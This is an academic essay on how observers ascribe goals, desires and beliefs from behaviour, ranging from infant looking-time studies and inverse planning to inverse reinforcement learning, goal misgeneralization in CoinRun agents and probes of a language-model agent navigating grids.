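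A person can represent an outcome without wanting it, and Marien and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the two. People were quicker to start squeezing a handgrip when researchers had activated their idea of physical exertion, but they kept squeezing harder or longer than others only if positive words had accompanied that idea. So the thought of an outcome may be enough to start a movement, while continuing once it becomes tiring depends on something more like a desire.

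Someone who explains the rat's behavior by beliefs and desires can reply that an association may be how its brain implements a means-end belief. A pocket calculator works by switching voltages, but it still adds. If some state of the rat keeps track of what pressing does and combines with the value of food to produce pressing when that makes sense, then that state does what a means-end belief does, whatever it is made of.

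This reply is right about associations in general, but it doesn't apply to every association. A rat that always drinks just after eating would experience food and drinking together, although drinking has never produced food. If only a two-way association guided the rat, thinking of food should make it drink, even when it wanted food and not water. A rat with a means-end belief wouldn't drink to get food. Someone who favours associations could add that the rat stores which event came first, or whether its own action made the difference, but each addition makes the association more like the belief it was meant to replace.

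It is also risky to assume that the associative explanation is the safe one. A picture or sound that goes with a food can make people work harder at whatever earns that food. *Human appetitive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, a review, argues that this effect is goal-directed in people and explains it in terms of what they think about the situation, although it is easy to attribute to association. In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) warns against both failing to consider associative learning as an explanation of complex animal behaviour and assuming that an associative explanation must be better than a more cognitive one.

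A remaining worry is that a rat may be able to use its "belief" about the lever only to press or not press, while a person who believes that a lever delivers food can also use this to advise a friend or sabotage the machine. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, thinks that an animal can have its own reasons even if they work only in one context, as long as it can make mistakes and its reasons depend on one another. A rat makes a mistake when it presses the lever of an empty dispenser, and it connects two things it learned separately when it presses less after being ill elsewhere. Perhaps it could do neither outside its box, just as a child may give the right change at her mother's market stall but be unable to do the same sum at school.

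## Identifying the goal of an action without attributing mental states

To find out whether a rat presses a lever because it wants food, a psychologist can spoil the food and test the rat again. People who watch one another can rarely run such a test, yet they identify goals all the time. In *Interacting Mindreaders*, Butterfill imagines two people at a low table with a few objects in plain view. One reaches for a duck, and the other can apparently see that grasping it is the goal without first working out what the person reaching believes or intends.

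We can identify an action's goal without attributing mental states only because a goal is an outcome, not a state of mind. Identifying goals this way would be useful to anyone who doesn't yet understand intentions. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, argues that understanding intentions requires some grasp of how they fit into plans, and a baby who sees a hand reach for a duck presumably knows nothing about plans.

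### A relation that an observer can detect

In a set of slides, Butterfill, in *Goal Ascription*, asks what such an observer would need. If *a* is an action and *G* is an outcome, she needs a relation R(*a*, *G*) that meets three conditions:

1. R(*a*, *G*) holds, reliably, when and only when *a* is directed at *G*.
2. An observer can readily detect whether it holds.
3. She can do so without any knowledge of mental states.

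Observers can use this relation to identify *G* as the goal even if it isn't what makes *G* the goal. A birdwatcher can pick out robins by their red breasts, although a robin dyed blue would still be a robin. So someone who thinks that every purposive action comes from an intention can accept that observers identify goals without attributing intentions.

Causation doesn't meet the first condition, because Beatrice's accident broke an egg, which wasn't her goal, and Lucina's waving was directed at stopping a taxi although no taxi stopped. Perhaps an outcome *G* is a goal of an action *a* when the function of *a* is to bring about *G*. But functions often depend on history, which an observer can't readily detect.

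Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, suggest a better candidate for R, namely that *a* is the most justifiable action towards *G* available within the constraints of reality. Suppose a small circle jumps over a wall and stops beside a large circle. If the wall is solid, jumping is the shortest way to get there, so R holds between the jump and reaching the large circle. If the small circle makes exactly the same jump with the wall gone, R no longer holds, because a straight line would be shorter, even though the movement and its result are the same. An observer who uses this rule should look for another goal, or conclude that there isn't one.

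The rule also lets her predict what an agent will do. If the goal is to reach the large circle and the wall is gone, she should expect the small circle to go straight there. Working out exactly which action is most efficient would take detailed knowledge of bodies and energy, but Butterfill quotes Csibra and Gergely's suggestion that infants can estimate efficiency from the length of a path or the number of steps.

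Csibra and Gergely call this way of interpreting actions the teleological stance. They illustrate it with two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by a later outcome that justifies it, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by an earlier state of the chicken. An observer who gives the first answer needs to represent the road, the crossing and the other side, but nothing in the chicken's mind.

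As it stands, the rule accepts too many outcomes. In another of Butterfill's examples, Hannah kicks a ball, which stops her sisters from scoring and also breaks a window. Kicking a ball hard at a window is an excellent way to break it, but Hannah truthfully says that this wasn't her goal. Butterfill therefore proposes a longer inference. An observer has evidence that *G* is a goal of an action if:

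- the action has some goal
- actions of this type are normally a means to outcomes like *G* in such situations
- agents of this type don't typically have a significantly better means available
- *G* is typically desirable for such agents
- no other outcome is at least comparably desirable and also fits the action this well

Stopping the other side from scoring is usually worth doing, and breaking a window usually isn't, so the observer reaches the right answer about Hannah. She doesn't need to attribute a desire to Hannah, because the inference is about what is good for agents *like* Hannah. For the same reason, the observer will get it wrong if Hannah is in a temper and wants to break the window. Butterfill says only that the evidence is defeasible. If everything on the list is true and *G* still isn't the goal, the agent has unusual tastes or abilities, or the action was a poor choice,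 or the situation isn't normal. In some circumstances, an observer can reasonably assume that none of these is the case.

The inference can't identify the goal when an action is the best way to achieve two equally attractive outcomes. It also fails if the observer doesn't know what an action is a means to, which Butterfill calls the problem of opaque means. Most people who see someone twist half a lime on a reamer can tell that the goal is to get juice. But someone who has never seen a lame, a blade for scoring dough, may not know why a baker is slashing a loaf with one.

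### What infants expect

Researchers have tested whether infants interpret actions in this way by showing them an event repeatedly until they lose interest, then measuring how long they look at two variations on it. Researchers usually treat longer looking as a sign that the infants didn't expect the event.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed infants an animation of a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. They then removed the rectangle. In one test event the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump. Infants in a control group, who had first seen the small circle jump when there was nothing to jump over, did not look longer at the jump. Csibra and Gergely report that 9-month-olds also look longer at the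 unnecessary jump.

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment tested whether infants connect a reach with an object or with a place. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, 6- and 9-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects. The experimenter then swapped the objects' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand went to the same place and grasped the other object than when it went to a new place and grasped the same object.

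Csibra and Gergely's rule can't explain this result by itself. Before the swap, the reach is an equally good way to grasp the toy and to get the hand to a certain place. So an infant who expects the hand to follow the toy must have some further reason to think the goal is to grasp the toy, perhaps that people reach for things more often than for places.

Other researchers have extended both findings:

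- Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) list versions of Woodward's experiment in which the agent picks up the object, or in which the whole agent approaches it.
- Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that even 3-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves, can learn whether someone is reaching for an object or a place. They didn't learn this from passive movements.
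- In an experiment by Duh and Wang, which *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes, 14-month-olds attributed a goal to a person who later switched objects, but only if her first three actions were all on the same object.
- Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, showed animations of agents working together to 32 infants aged 14 months. Each agent acted efficiently, but the infants looked longer when the combination of their actions was inefficient (*d* = 0.79, just below the usual threshold for a large difference).

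A simpler explanation is that infants respond to features of the display and not to goals. But if they preferred new movements, they should have looked longer at the straight path in Gergely and colleagues' experiment, because the jump was the familiar movement. In Woodward's experiment, the hand might have drawn the infants' attention to one toy, so that they noticed when it touched the other. Any moving object that touched the toy should then have had the same effect, but 9-month-olds didn't respond to an inanimate object as they did to a hand. Woodward argues in a later review that neither repeated contact nor attention readily explains the results.

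Csibra and Gergely report that infants expected an animated circle to move efficiently even when the animation contained no cues that it was alive or an agent. This suggests that infants don't need a simple cue, such as whether a thing moves by itself, to form that expectation.

*Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best evidence against explanations that appeal only to movement. In three experiments, including a preregistered replication, 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months watched an animated agent jump over trenches of different depths to reach its goals. The jumps were physically identical and never failed, so only the danger varied. The infants expected the agent to avoid unnecessary danger, and they inferred which goal it preferred from how much danger it risked for each. They could have done neither by tracking only the length or shape of the agent's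 path.

In a related case, a simpler explanation has fit the evidence better. Earlier researchers had found that 14-month-olds copy an adult's odd way of doing something, such as switching on a lamp with her forehead, when her hands are free. They are less likely to copy her when her hands are busy, perhaps because they think she had no better option. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested instead that something in the scene was distracting the infants. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were, they got the opposite of what the rational explanation predicts. Infants can therefore appear to reason about efficiency when they are doing something simpler, though this result doesn't directly undermine the looking-time experiments.

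How researchers measure expectation also matters. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, 9-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped a new object, as in Woodward's experiment. But before the hand arrived, the infants looked to the old location. Other researchers have found that infants do anticipate which object a hand will reach for. So Woodward's result is well established for how infants react to a completed reach, but it is less certain that they use the goal to predict the reach.

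Several laboratories also worked together on *The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023), which analysed goal attribution in infants with more than one method. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a coordinated replication, in many laboratories, of a related experiment in which infants see one character help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Infants didn't reliably choose the helper. Choosing the helper would have suggested that they knew what the climber was trying to do, but they could know this and not care who helped.

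None of these experiments shows that infants don't attribute mental states. An infant might think that the circle wants to reach the other circle, and Csibra and Gergely accept that their evidence can't rule this out. They suggest testing children with autism, who have particular difficulty attributing mental states. If infants identify goals by attributing desires, these children should do badly on tasks like the one with the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass, but nobody had done the test when they wrote.

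### Capturing a relation without representing it

An observer who uses R(*a*, *G*) may not need any idea of what it is for an action to be directed at an outcome. Sinigaglia and Butterfill distinguish two ways of identifying a goal, only one of which requires such an idea. In representational goal ascription, the observer represents the action, the outcome and the relation between them that makes the outcome a goal. In functional goal ascription, she represents an outcome but not the relation, and some process ensures that the outcome is a goal of the action she is watching. Similarly, a coin-sorting machine uses slots of different widths to put each coin in the tube for its value, without representing what any coin is worth.

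Sinigaglia and Butterfill point out that most experiments with infants test only functional ascription. An infant who expects a hand to go to the toy must represent grasping the toy, but need not think of grasping it *as* the goal.

They argue that motor processes can do this kind of ascription. Motor representations of outcomes such as grasping, which can direct a person's own actions, also occur when she watches someone else act. Suppose you see a hand start to move towards a cup and a spoon:

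1. You represent an outcome motorically, say grasping the cup.
2. This triggers a process like the one that would plan your own grasp, and the process generates expectations about how the hand will move and what shape it will take.
3. If the hand closes into a narrow pinch, which would suit the spoon better, the expectations are wrong, and this weakens your representation of grasping the cup.
4. A representation of grasping the spoon would generate better expectations, so it survives.

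A wrong prediction is a reason to correct your movement when you are acting, but a reason to change which outcome you represent when you are watching someone else. In his slides, Butterfill turns this idea into another candidate for R, which holds when a planning mechanism that had to produce *G* would plan *a*. The observer doesn't need to judge whether *a* is justifiable, because she can use her own planning to tell whether R holds.

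The claim about weakening is a conjecture, but there is evidence that people use something like planning when they watch actions. Someone who sees the start of a grasp often looks at its target before the hand reaches it. Sinigaglia and Butterfill cite experiments in which interfering with observers' motor abilities disrupted these eye movements, and others in which making observers perform a conflicting action could eliminate them.

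Speed is another reason to think that some ascription works in this way. Clarke, in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, points out that Csibra and Gergely's rule seems to require reasoning in which any new fact could matter. If Bob wants a biscuit, it makes sense for him to reach into the tin unless it is locked, and even a locked tin may have a hole in the back. Yet in a study by Reddy and others, 3-month-olds adjusted their posture within about 100 milliseconds of an adult starting to pick them up. By one estimate, just identifying a speech sound takes 125 to 167 milliseconds. Clarke tentatively concludes that systems like those for perception identify some goals, but he admits that the babies may have been responding to some feature of the adult's movement rather than to the goal.

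Sinigaglia and Butterfill deny that motor processes could ascribe goals representationally. If the directedness of an action at an outcome consists in its relation to an intention, a motor process would have to represent an intention, and no motor process does. The same applies if it consists in a relation to a motor representation or in having a function, because motor processes don't represent motor representations or functions either.

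This argument may be too quick, because someone can represent that a glass contains water without representing hydrogen or oxygen. Perhaps an observer could also represent that an action is directed at an outcome without representing what this directedness consists in. But Sinigaglia and Butterfill could reply that the process they describe doesn't need to represent this directedness at all. It only has to keep the outcomes that predict well and drop the others.

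#### Evidence from impaired movement

Motor processes may still help people make judgements about goals. Sinigaglia and Butterfill describe a study by Pazzaglia and others of people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement that brain damage can cause. Participants had to identify goals, such as cutting paper or drinking through a straw, from sounds alone. People with limb apraxia were worse at recognising the goals of hand actions, and people with apraxia of the face and mouth were worse at recognising the goals of mouth actions. Neither group had general difficulty recognising sounds. If the damage had only made people worse at listening or at understanding the task, it should have affected both kinds of action.

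These participants made judgements, so the study concerns representational ascription, which motor processes supposedly can't do. Sinigaglia and Butterfill explain the judgements by proposing that motor representations affect how an observer experiences an action, and that this experience gives her a reason for her judgement. They cite a study by Funk and others which found that people who couldn't represent a hand action motorically were also insensitive to the limits on how a hand can move.

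*Looking Ahead* (Ambrosini, Reddy and colleagues, 2013) provides similar evidence from infants. When an adult reached with the whole hand, 6-month-olds looked ahead to the target, but infants did this for a precision grip only from 8 months.

However, motor processes can't be the only way to identify goals. The small circle has no hands, and it would be hard for an infant to plan its movements as if they were her own. In *Goal representation in the infant brain*, activity in an infant brain region that represents goals didn't depend on whether the infant could perform the action. Woo's 3-month-olds identified the goals of reaches they couldn't yet make. *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* reports that, according to recent theories, infants may therefore rely on their own motor experience for some actions and on visible cues for others.

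### When the agent is mistaken

Ayesha wants some chocolate. She thinks it is behind a red screen, but it is behind a green one. She walks to the red screen. This example, from Butterfill and Apperly's *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (2016), is a problem for Csibra and Gergely's rule. An observer who follows the rule and knows where the chocolate is can't conclude that getting it is Ayesha's goal, because walking to the green screen would be a better way to get it. If there happens to be a biscuit behind the red screen, the rule wrongly suggests that her goal is to get the biscuit. If nothing is there, the rule may not identify any goal.

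An observer who shares Ayesha's mistake does better at identifying her goal. He also thinks that the chocolate is behind the red screen, so her walk looks to him like the best way to get it. The rule's success depends on the observer and the agent seeing the situation in the same way, even if both are wrong about it.

Csibra and Gergely accept that the teleological stance fails when people act on false beliefs or pretend. They think children later extend it, much as mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. The child applies the same rule to a fictional situation that she attributes to the agent's mind. Ayesha's walk is the most justifiable way to get the chocolate in a situation where the chocolate is behind the red screen. The extended rule identifies her goal correctly but no longer meets the third condition on R, because the observer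 needs to know what Ayesha believes.

This extension also gives the observer new ways to influence Ayesha. As Csibra and Gergely note, someone who can't attribute mental states can change what another person does only by changing the world, for example by blocking her path. An observer who knows that Ayesha is mistaken can also tell her where the chocolate is.

Young children may cope with mistaken agents earlier than this account suggests. In an experiment by Buttelmann and others, toddlers saw an adult try to open a box that no longer contained her toy, and helped by getting the toy from another box. Pierre Jacob asks in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* how they could have recognised her error without representing what she falsely believed. By contrast, *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* found no sign in measurements of 18-month-olds' pupils that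 they correctly predicted what an agent with a false belief would do. But they didn't predict what an agent with a true belief would do either, so the result is little evidence about false beliefs in particular.

#### Michael and Christensen's criticism

Butterfill and Apperly proposed that infants, and adults who have to respond quickly, track others' beliefs by a simpler method that they call minimal mindreading. A minimal mindreader attributes registrations instead of beliefs. A registration relates an agent to an object and a location. For example, Ayesha registers the chocolate as being behind the red screen. The process is fast because it is largely isolated from the rest of what the observer knows.

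Michael and Christensen objected in 2016 that this proposal takes goal ascription for granted. To work out what Ayesha believes from her walk, an observer has to know that she is after the chocolate, but the observer may first have to know what she believes to know that. They doubted that a fast, isolated process could identify both her goal and her belief. In their view, Butterfill and Apperly must either accept that several systems work together under the control of slower, more effortful thought, or invent new representations just to solve the problem.

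Butterfill and Apperly reject this choice, saying that a process can stay simple even when its results contribute to sophisticated behaviour. For example, infants can track up to about three objects. Older infants use this ability to choose which of two boxes of food to crawl to, but the limit remains.

Butterfill and Apperly also offer an answer to the objection that no fast process could identify goals. They suggest that motor processes could, though only as a coherent conjecture. Motor processes can work with situations that aren't real, since people can rehearse in imagination an action they aren't performing. So when you watch Ayesha, your motor processes might generate expectations for the situation as she *registers* it. Given the goal of retrieving the chocolate, they would then correctly predict that she will walk to the red screen. This means giving up the third condition in such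 cases, because a registration is a simple mental state, but the observer still doesn't have to attribute an intention.

Michael and Christensen also asked how a minimal mindreader could predict which goal an agent will pursue next. Butterfill and Apperly answer with a simple notion of preference, which relates an agent to a pair of outcomes and a probability. Each time an agent reaches for a ball when she could have reached for a teddy, the probability linked to that pair goes up. Once the probability is high enough, the observer expects her not to reach for the teddy. This fits Woodward's results, and the observer only needs to keep a record of what the agent has done.

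A finding about new objects suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports that infants expected an agent to keep pursuing the same object after other objects appeared, provided its earlier action had been efficient. The infants had never seen the agent choose between the old object and the new ones, so a record of past choices would have given them no expectation. They must have used something else, perhaps the efficiency of the earlier action.

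Brozzo, in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, makes a similar proposal about intentions. She thinks some observers attribute "proto-intentions", which need to be consistent only within a particular context. She wants to explain results such as those of Behne and others, who had an adult fail to give an infant a toy, either because she was unwilling or because it kept slipping from her hand. Older infants reacted differently in the two cases, even though they didn't get the toy in either.

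Minimal mindreading should also fail to represent someone as wrong about which thing an object is, because a registration relates an agent to the object however she thinks of it. Butterfill and Apperly cite studies in which 3-year-olds' eye movements and adults' rapid responses were sensitive to an agent's false belief about whether an object existed, but not to a false belief about its identity. Someone using only minimal mindreading could tell that Oedipus was trying to marry Jocasta, but couldn't represent that he didn't know she was his mother.

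## Inferring what an agent wants and believes from what it does

People act on their desires and beliefs together, so different pairs of desire and belief can produce the same action. Someone who knows that the goal of Lucina's waving is a taxi's stopping can reasonably guess that she wants a ride and believes that taxis often use this street, but neither follows from the goal. She may want to return a phone that a driver dropped, and she may have little hope that a taxi will come.

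### Tea or coffee

Suppose Beatrice wants either tea or coffee, and believes that one of the two flasks on a table holds tea and the other coffee. An observer doesn't know which drink she wants or which she believes is on the left, so he treats the four possible combinations of desire and belief as equally likely. If she believes the drink she wants is on the left, she goes left with probability 0.9. Otherwise she goes left with probability 0.1, perhaps through carelessness.

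Beatrice goes left. The observer multiplies the initial probability of each pair by the probability that someone with that desire and belief would go left. He then divides by the total, 0.5, so that the results add up to 1:

| She wants | She believes the left flask holds | Probability before | Chance of going left | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tea | Tea | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
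| Tea | Coffee | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Coffee | Tea | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Coffee | Coffee | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The probability that Beatrice wants what she believes is on the left has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. But the probability that she wants tea is still 0.5 (0.45 + 0.05), and so is the probability that she believes the tea is on the left. The observer has learned how her desire and belief are related, but not what either one is. He can be fairly confident that she went left to drink from the left-hand flask, but he can't tell whether she wanted tea or coffee.

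Watching her make the same choice again doesn't help him work out which drink she wants. If she goes left ten times and never finds out what is in the flask, he can be almost certain that she wants what she believes is there. But the probability that she wants tea will still be 0.5, because someone who wants tea and believes it is on the left is exactly as likely to make each trip as someone who wants coffee and believes that is on the left.

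He needs an observation that would be more likely if she wanted one drink than if she wanted the other. For example, he might learn independently that she watched someone pour tea into the left-hand flask. He can then rule out the pairs in which she believes it holds coffee, and the probability that she wants tea rises to 0.9. With weaker evidence about her belief, the probability rises less. It reaches 0.74 if he was only 80 per cent sure, before she moved, that she believed the tea was on the left.

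He could also change her belief and let her choose again. Suppose he opens the flasks in front of her, showing tea on the left and coffee on the right, and she now goes right. If she wants the same drink as before, the probability that she wants coffee is now 0.9, and the probability that she earlier believed the coffee was on the left is 0.82. Devaluation tests on rats are similar, but they change what the rat wants without changing what it has learned about the lever.

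He could ask her, but her answer would also be an action that depends on what she wants and believes. If she thinks he disapproves of coffee, she may say she wanted tea.

### Inverse planning

People often seem to know what others want after watching them for a few seconds. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers do this by running a model of planning backwards. The model describes how a planner chooses an action given a goal and a situation, and the observer uses it to work out which goal would have led to the action they saw in that situation.

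Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she changed her mind about where to go, or perhaps she had just posted a letter and was hurrying to her next errand. They call the observer's problem "ill-posed" because her movements alone don't determine which explanation is right. The observer also needs prior assumptions about what people tend to want and how their goals change.

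Their model describes agents moving through simple mazes. Each agent can stay where it is or take a step in one of eight directions. Until it reaches its goal, staying still or taking a straight step has a cost of 1, and a diagonal step costs √2. The agent usually takes the best available step but sometimes takes a worse one. The probability of each step is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Beatrice's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 fit this formula if β times the difference in value between her two options is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. The observer then uses Bayes' rule:

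P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

This formula has no term for the agent's beliefs. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole maze, so its beliefs match its surroundings. Their model is a probabilistic version of Csibra and Gergely's teleological stance, and it has the same difficulty with mistaken agents.

Baker and colleagues tested the model in three experiments in which people watched animated agents and inferred an agent's goal while it was still moving, inferred its goal at an earlier moment, or predicted what it would do next. The results supported the idea that people's inferences are approximately rational and can account for subgoals and goals that change, as well as a single fixed destination. This is evidence about how observers reason, and it doesn't show that they would be right about agents whose beliefs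 they didn't know.

Later work treats the agent's belief as unknown too. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models how people attribute a belief and a desire together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also models how people infer what the agent perceives.

An observer who sees more of an agent's route than in the tea-and-coffee case can infer more about what she wants and believes. Suppose Beatrice can see tea on the left, while a screen hides whatever is on the right. She walks past the tea, looks behind the screen, finds only water and comes back for the tea. Someone who wanted tea most would have had little reason to walk past it, so she probably wanted something else more and thought it might be behind the screen. The observer can infer this because he knows what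 she could see at each point and assumes she wasn't walking just for the sake of it.

### When can experiments identify a goal?

A related problem in computer science, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the agent's environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why many reward functions fit the same behaviour and when experiments can distinguish between them.

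They start from a theorem of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Let *R* list the rewards of all the states, and let π be the agent's policy, which gives the action it takes in each state. *P*_π contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under that policy, and *P*_a contains the probabilities if the agent takes action *a* instead. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The policy is optimal for *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

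(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

where *I* is the identity matrix. The expression (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. So the condition means that the agent could never do better by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy.

Many reward functions can meet this condition. If every state has the same reward, all policies are equally good, so an indifferent agent could behave in any way. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policies are best, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as when Abel and Ho double them. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) lead to the same choices as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh call these ambiguities "representational". No experiment can remove them, but except in the case of the indifferent agent they hardly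 matter, because the reward functions describe the same preferences in different units.

Other ambiguities matter more. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, and prefer to go through *y* when this doesn't make its journey longer. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away, it must value *y* too. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "experimental", because a different experiment can resolve it.

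They prove that experiments can identify the reward function as precisely as we like, apart from the choice of units, if:

- the agent acts optimally in every environment
- its reward function is the same in each environment, depends only on which state it reaches, and isn't constant
- the experimenter knows how each environment works and can make any action lead to any state with any probability
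- the experimenter can observe what the agent would do in every state.

The experimenter compares two states by forcing the agent to choose between staying in one and moving to the other. One experiment can compare many pairs at once and halve the number of candidates for the best state, so seven experiments are enough for 100 states. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way.

The experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and the other state is worth 0.7. The agent will gamble when α is 0.25, because the gamble is worth 0.75, but not when α is 0.375, because it is worth only 0.625. By narrowing the range between these two values of α, the experimenter can find that the agent is indifferent when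 α is 0.3, which means the other state is worth 0.7.

An agent that sometimes makes worse choices can reveal more about what it wants than one that never does. An optimal agent always takes the better of two drinks, however small the difference. If an agent chooses less consistently when two drinks are closer in value, the frequency of its choices shows how much better one is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents of roughly this kind, whose training encourages them to vary their choices. They prove that observers can recover the reward, up to a constant, if they see the agent act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different values of the discount factor γ.

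Amin and Singh don't explicitly mention beliefs in their conditions, but an agent that acts optimally in every environment must act as though it knew how each one worked. Beatrice doesn't meet this condition if she is wrong about the flasks. An experimenter who assumed that she knew what they held would misjudge her tastes, and further trials wouldn't correct the error if she made the same mistake each time. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 study of a language-model agent, Arghal, Chen and colleagues say that such conditions are unlikely to hold for agents of that kind. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others that differences between an agent's world model and its actual environment strictly limit what observers can infer about its goals.

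### The agent that ran past the coin

A well-known experiment shows how training can leave two goals indistinguishable. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent that aimed for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that aimed for the end of the level.

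Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

Counting how often the agent got the coin would have been misleading, because an agent running to the end will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

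More varied training helped, as long as it separated the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues used training levels that already differed in many other ways. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of those levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original result and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue them wherever they appeared.

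It is simpler to suppose that the ordinary agent isn't after the coin than that it wants the coin but believes the coin is at the end. That desire and belief would also send it to the right, but the agent chooses its moves from the image on the screen, and it runs past coins that appear there. *CoinRun* also describes a situation in which the ordinary agent stays stuck, while an agent trained by a different method goes back for the coin. Someone could still say that the ordinary agent fails to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

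An agent that reaches the end might have been heading for the wall or moving right. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "moving right" describes its behavior better than "reaching the wall" does.

They also examined the agent's critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and helps train the part of the system that chooses actions. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and highest when the character was touching the wall. Someone who treated the critic's estimate as the agent's desire would expect the character to stop at the wall, but it never did. So even a clear internal sign of value may not show what guides an agent's movements.

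In two other experiments, they separated different features of the goal:

- They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.
- They trained another agent to collect keys and open chests with them, but rewarded it only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Keys had been only a means to opening chests, but its behaviour was now directed at collecting them for their own sake.

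An agent that fails in a new situation may have no goal there. To test this, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable its movements would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed rule. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent which went to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance which rewards to consider and how likely each is.

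### Looking inside a language-model agent

Evidence from inside an agent might separate its desires from its beliefs if its behaviour doesn't. Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural and internal evidence in their study of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

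On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, and on the largest, 78.7 per cent were. Every move was optimal in open grids, but only 66.6 per cent were in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes kept the task equally difficult and did not significantly affect performance. This is some evidence that the model was heading for the goal square rather than, say, favouring one corner.

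Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this conflicted with the goal in its instructions. But the instructions also explained that keys open doors. These trials don't show whether the model was drawn to keys in themselves or wrongly treated the key as something it needed.

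To study the model's beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square of the grid contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The best kind of probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, but it was less reliable about walls.

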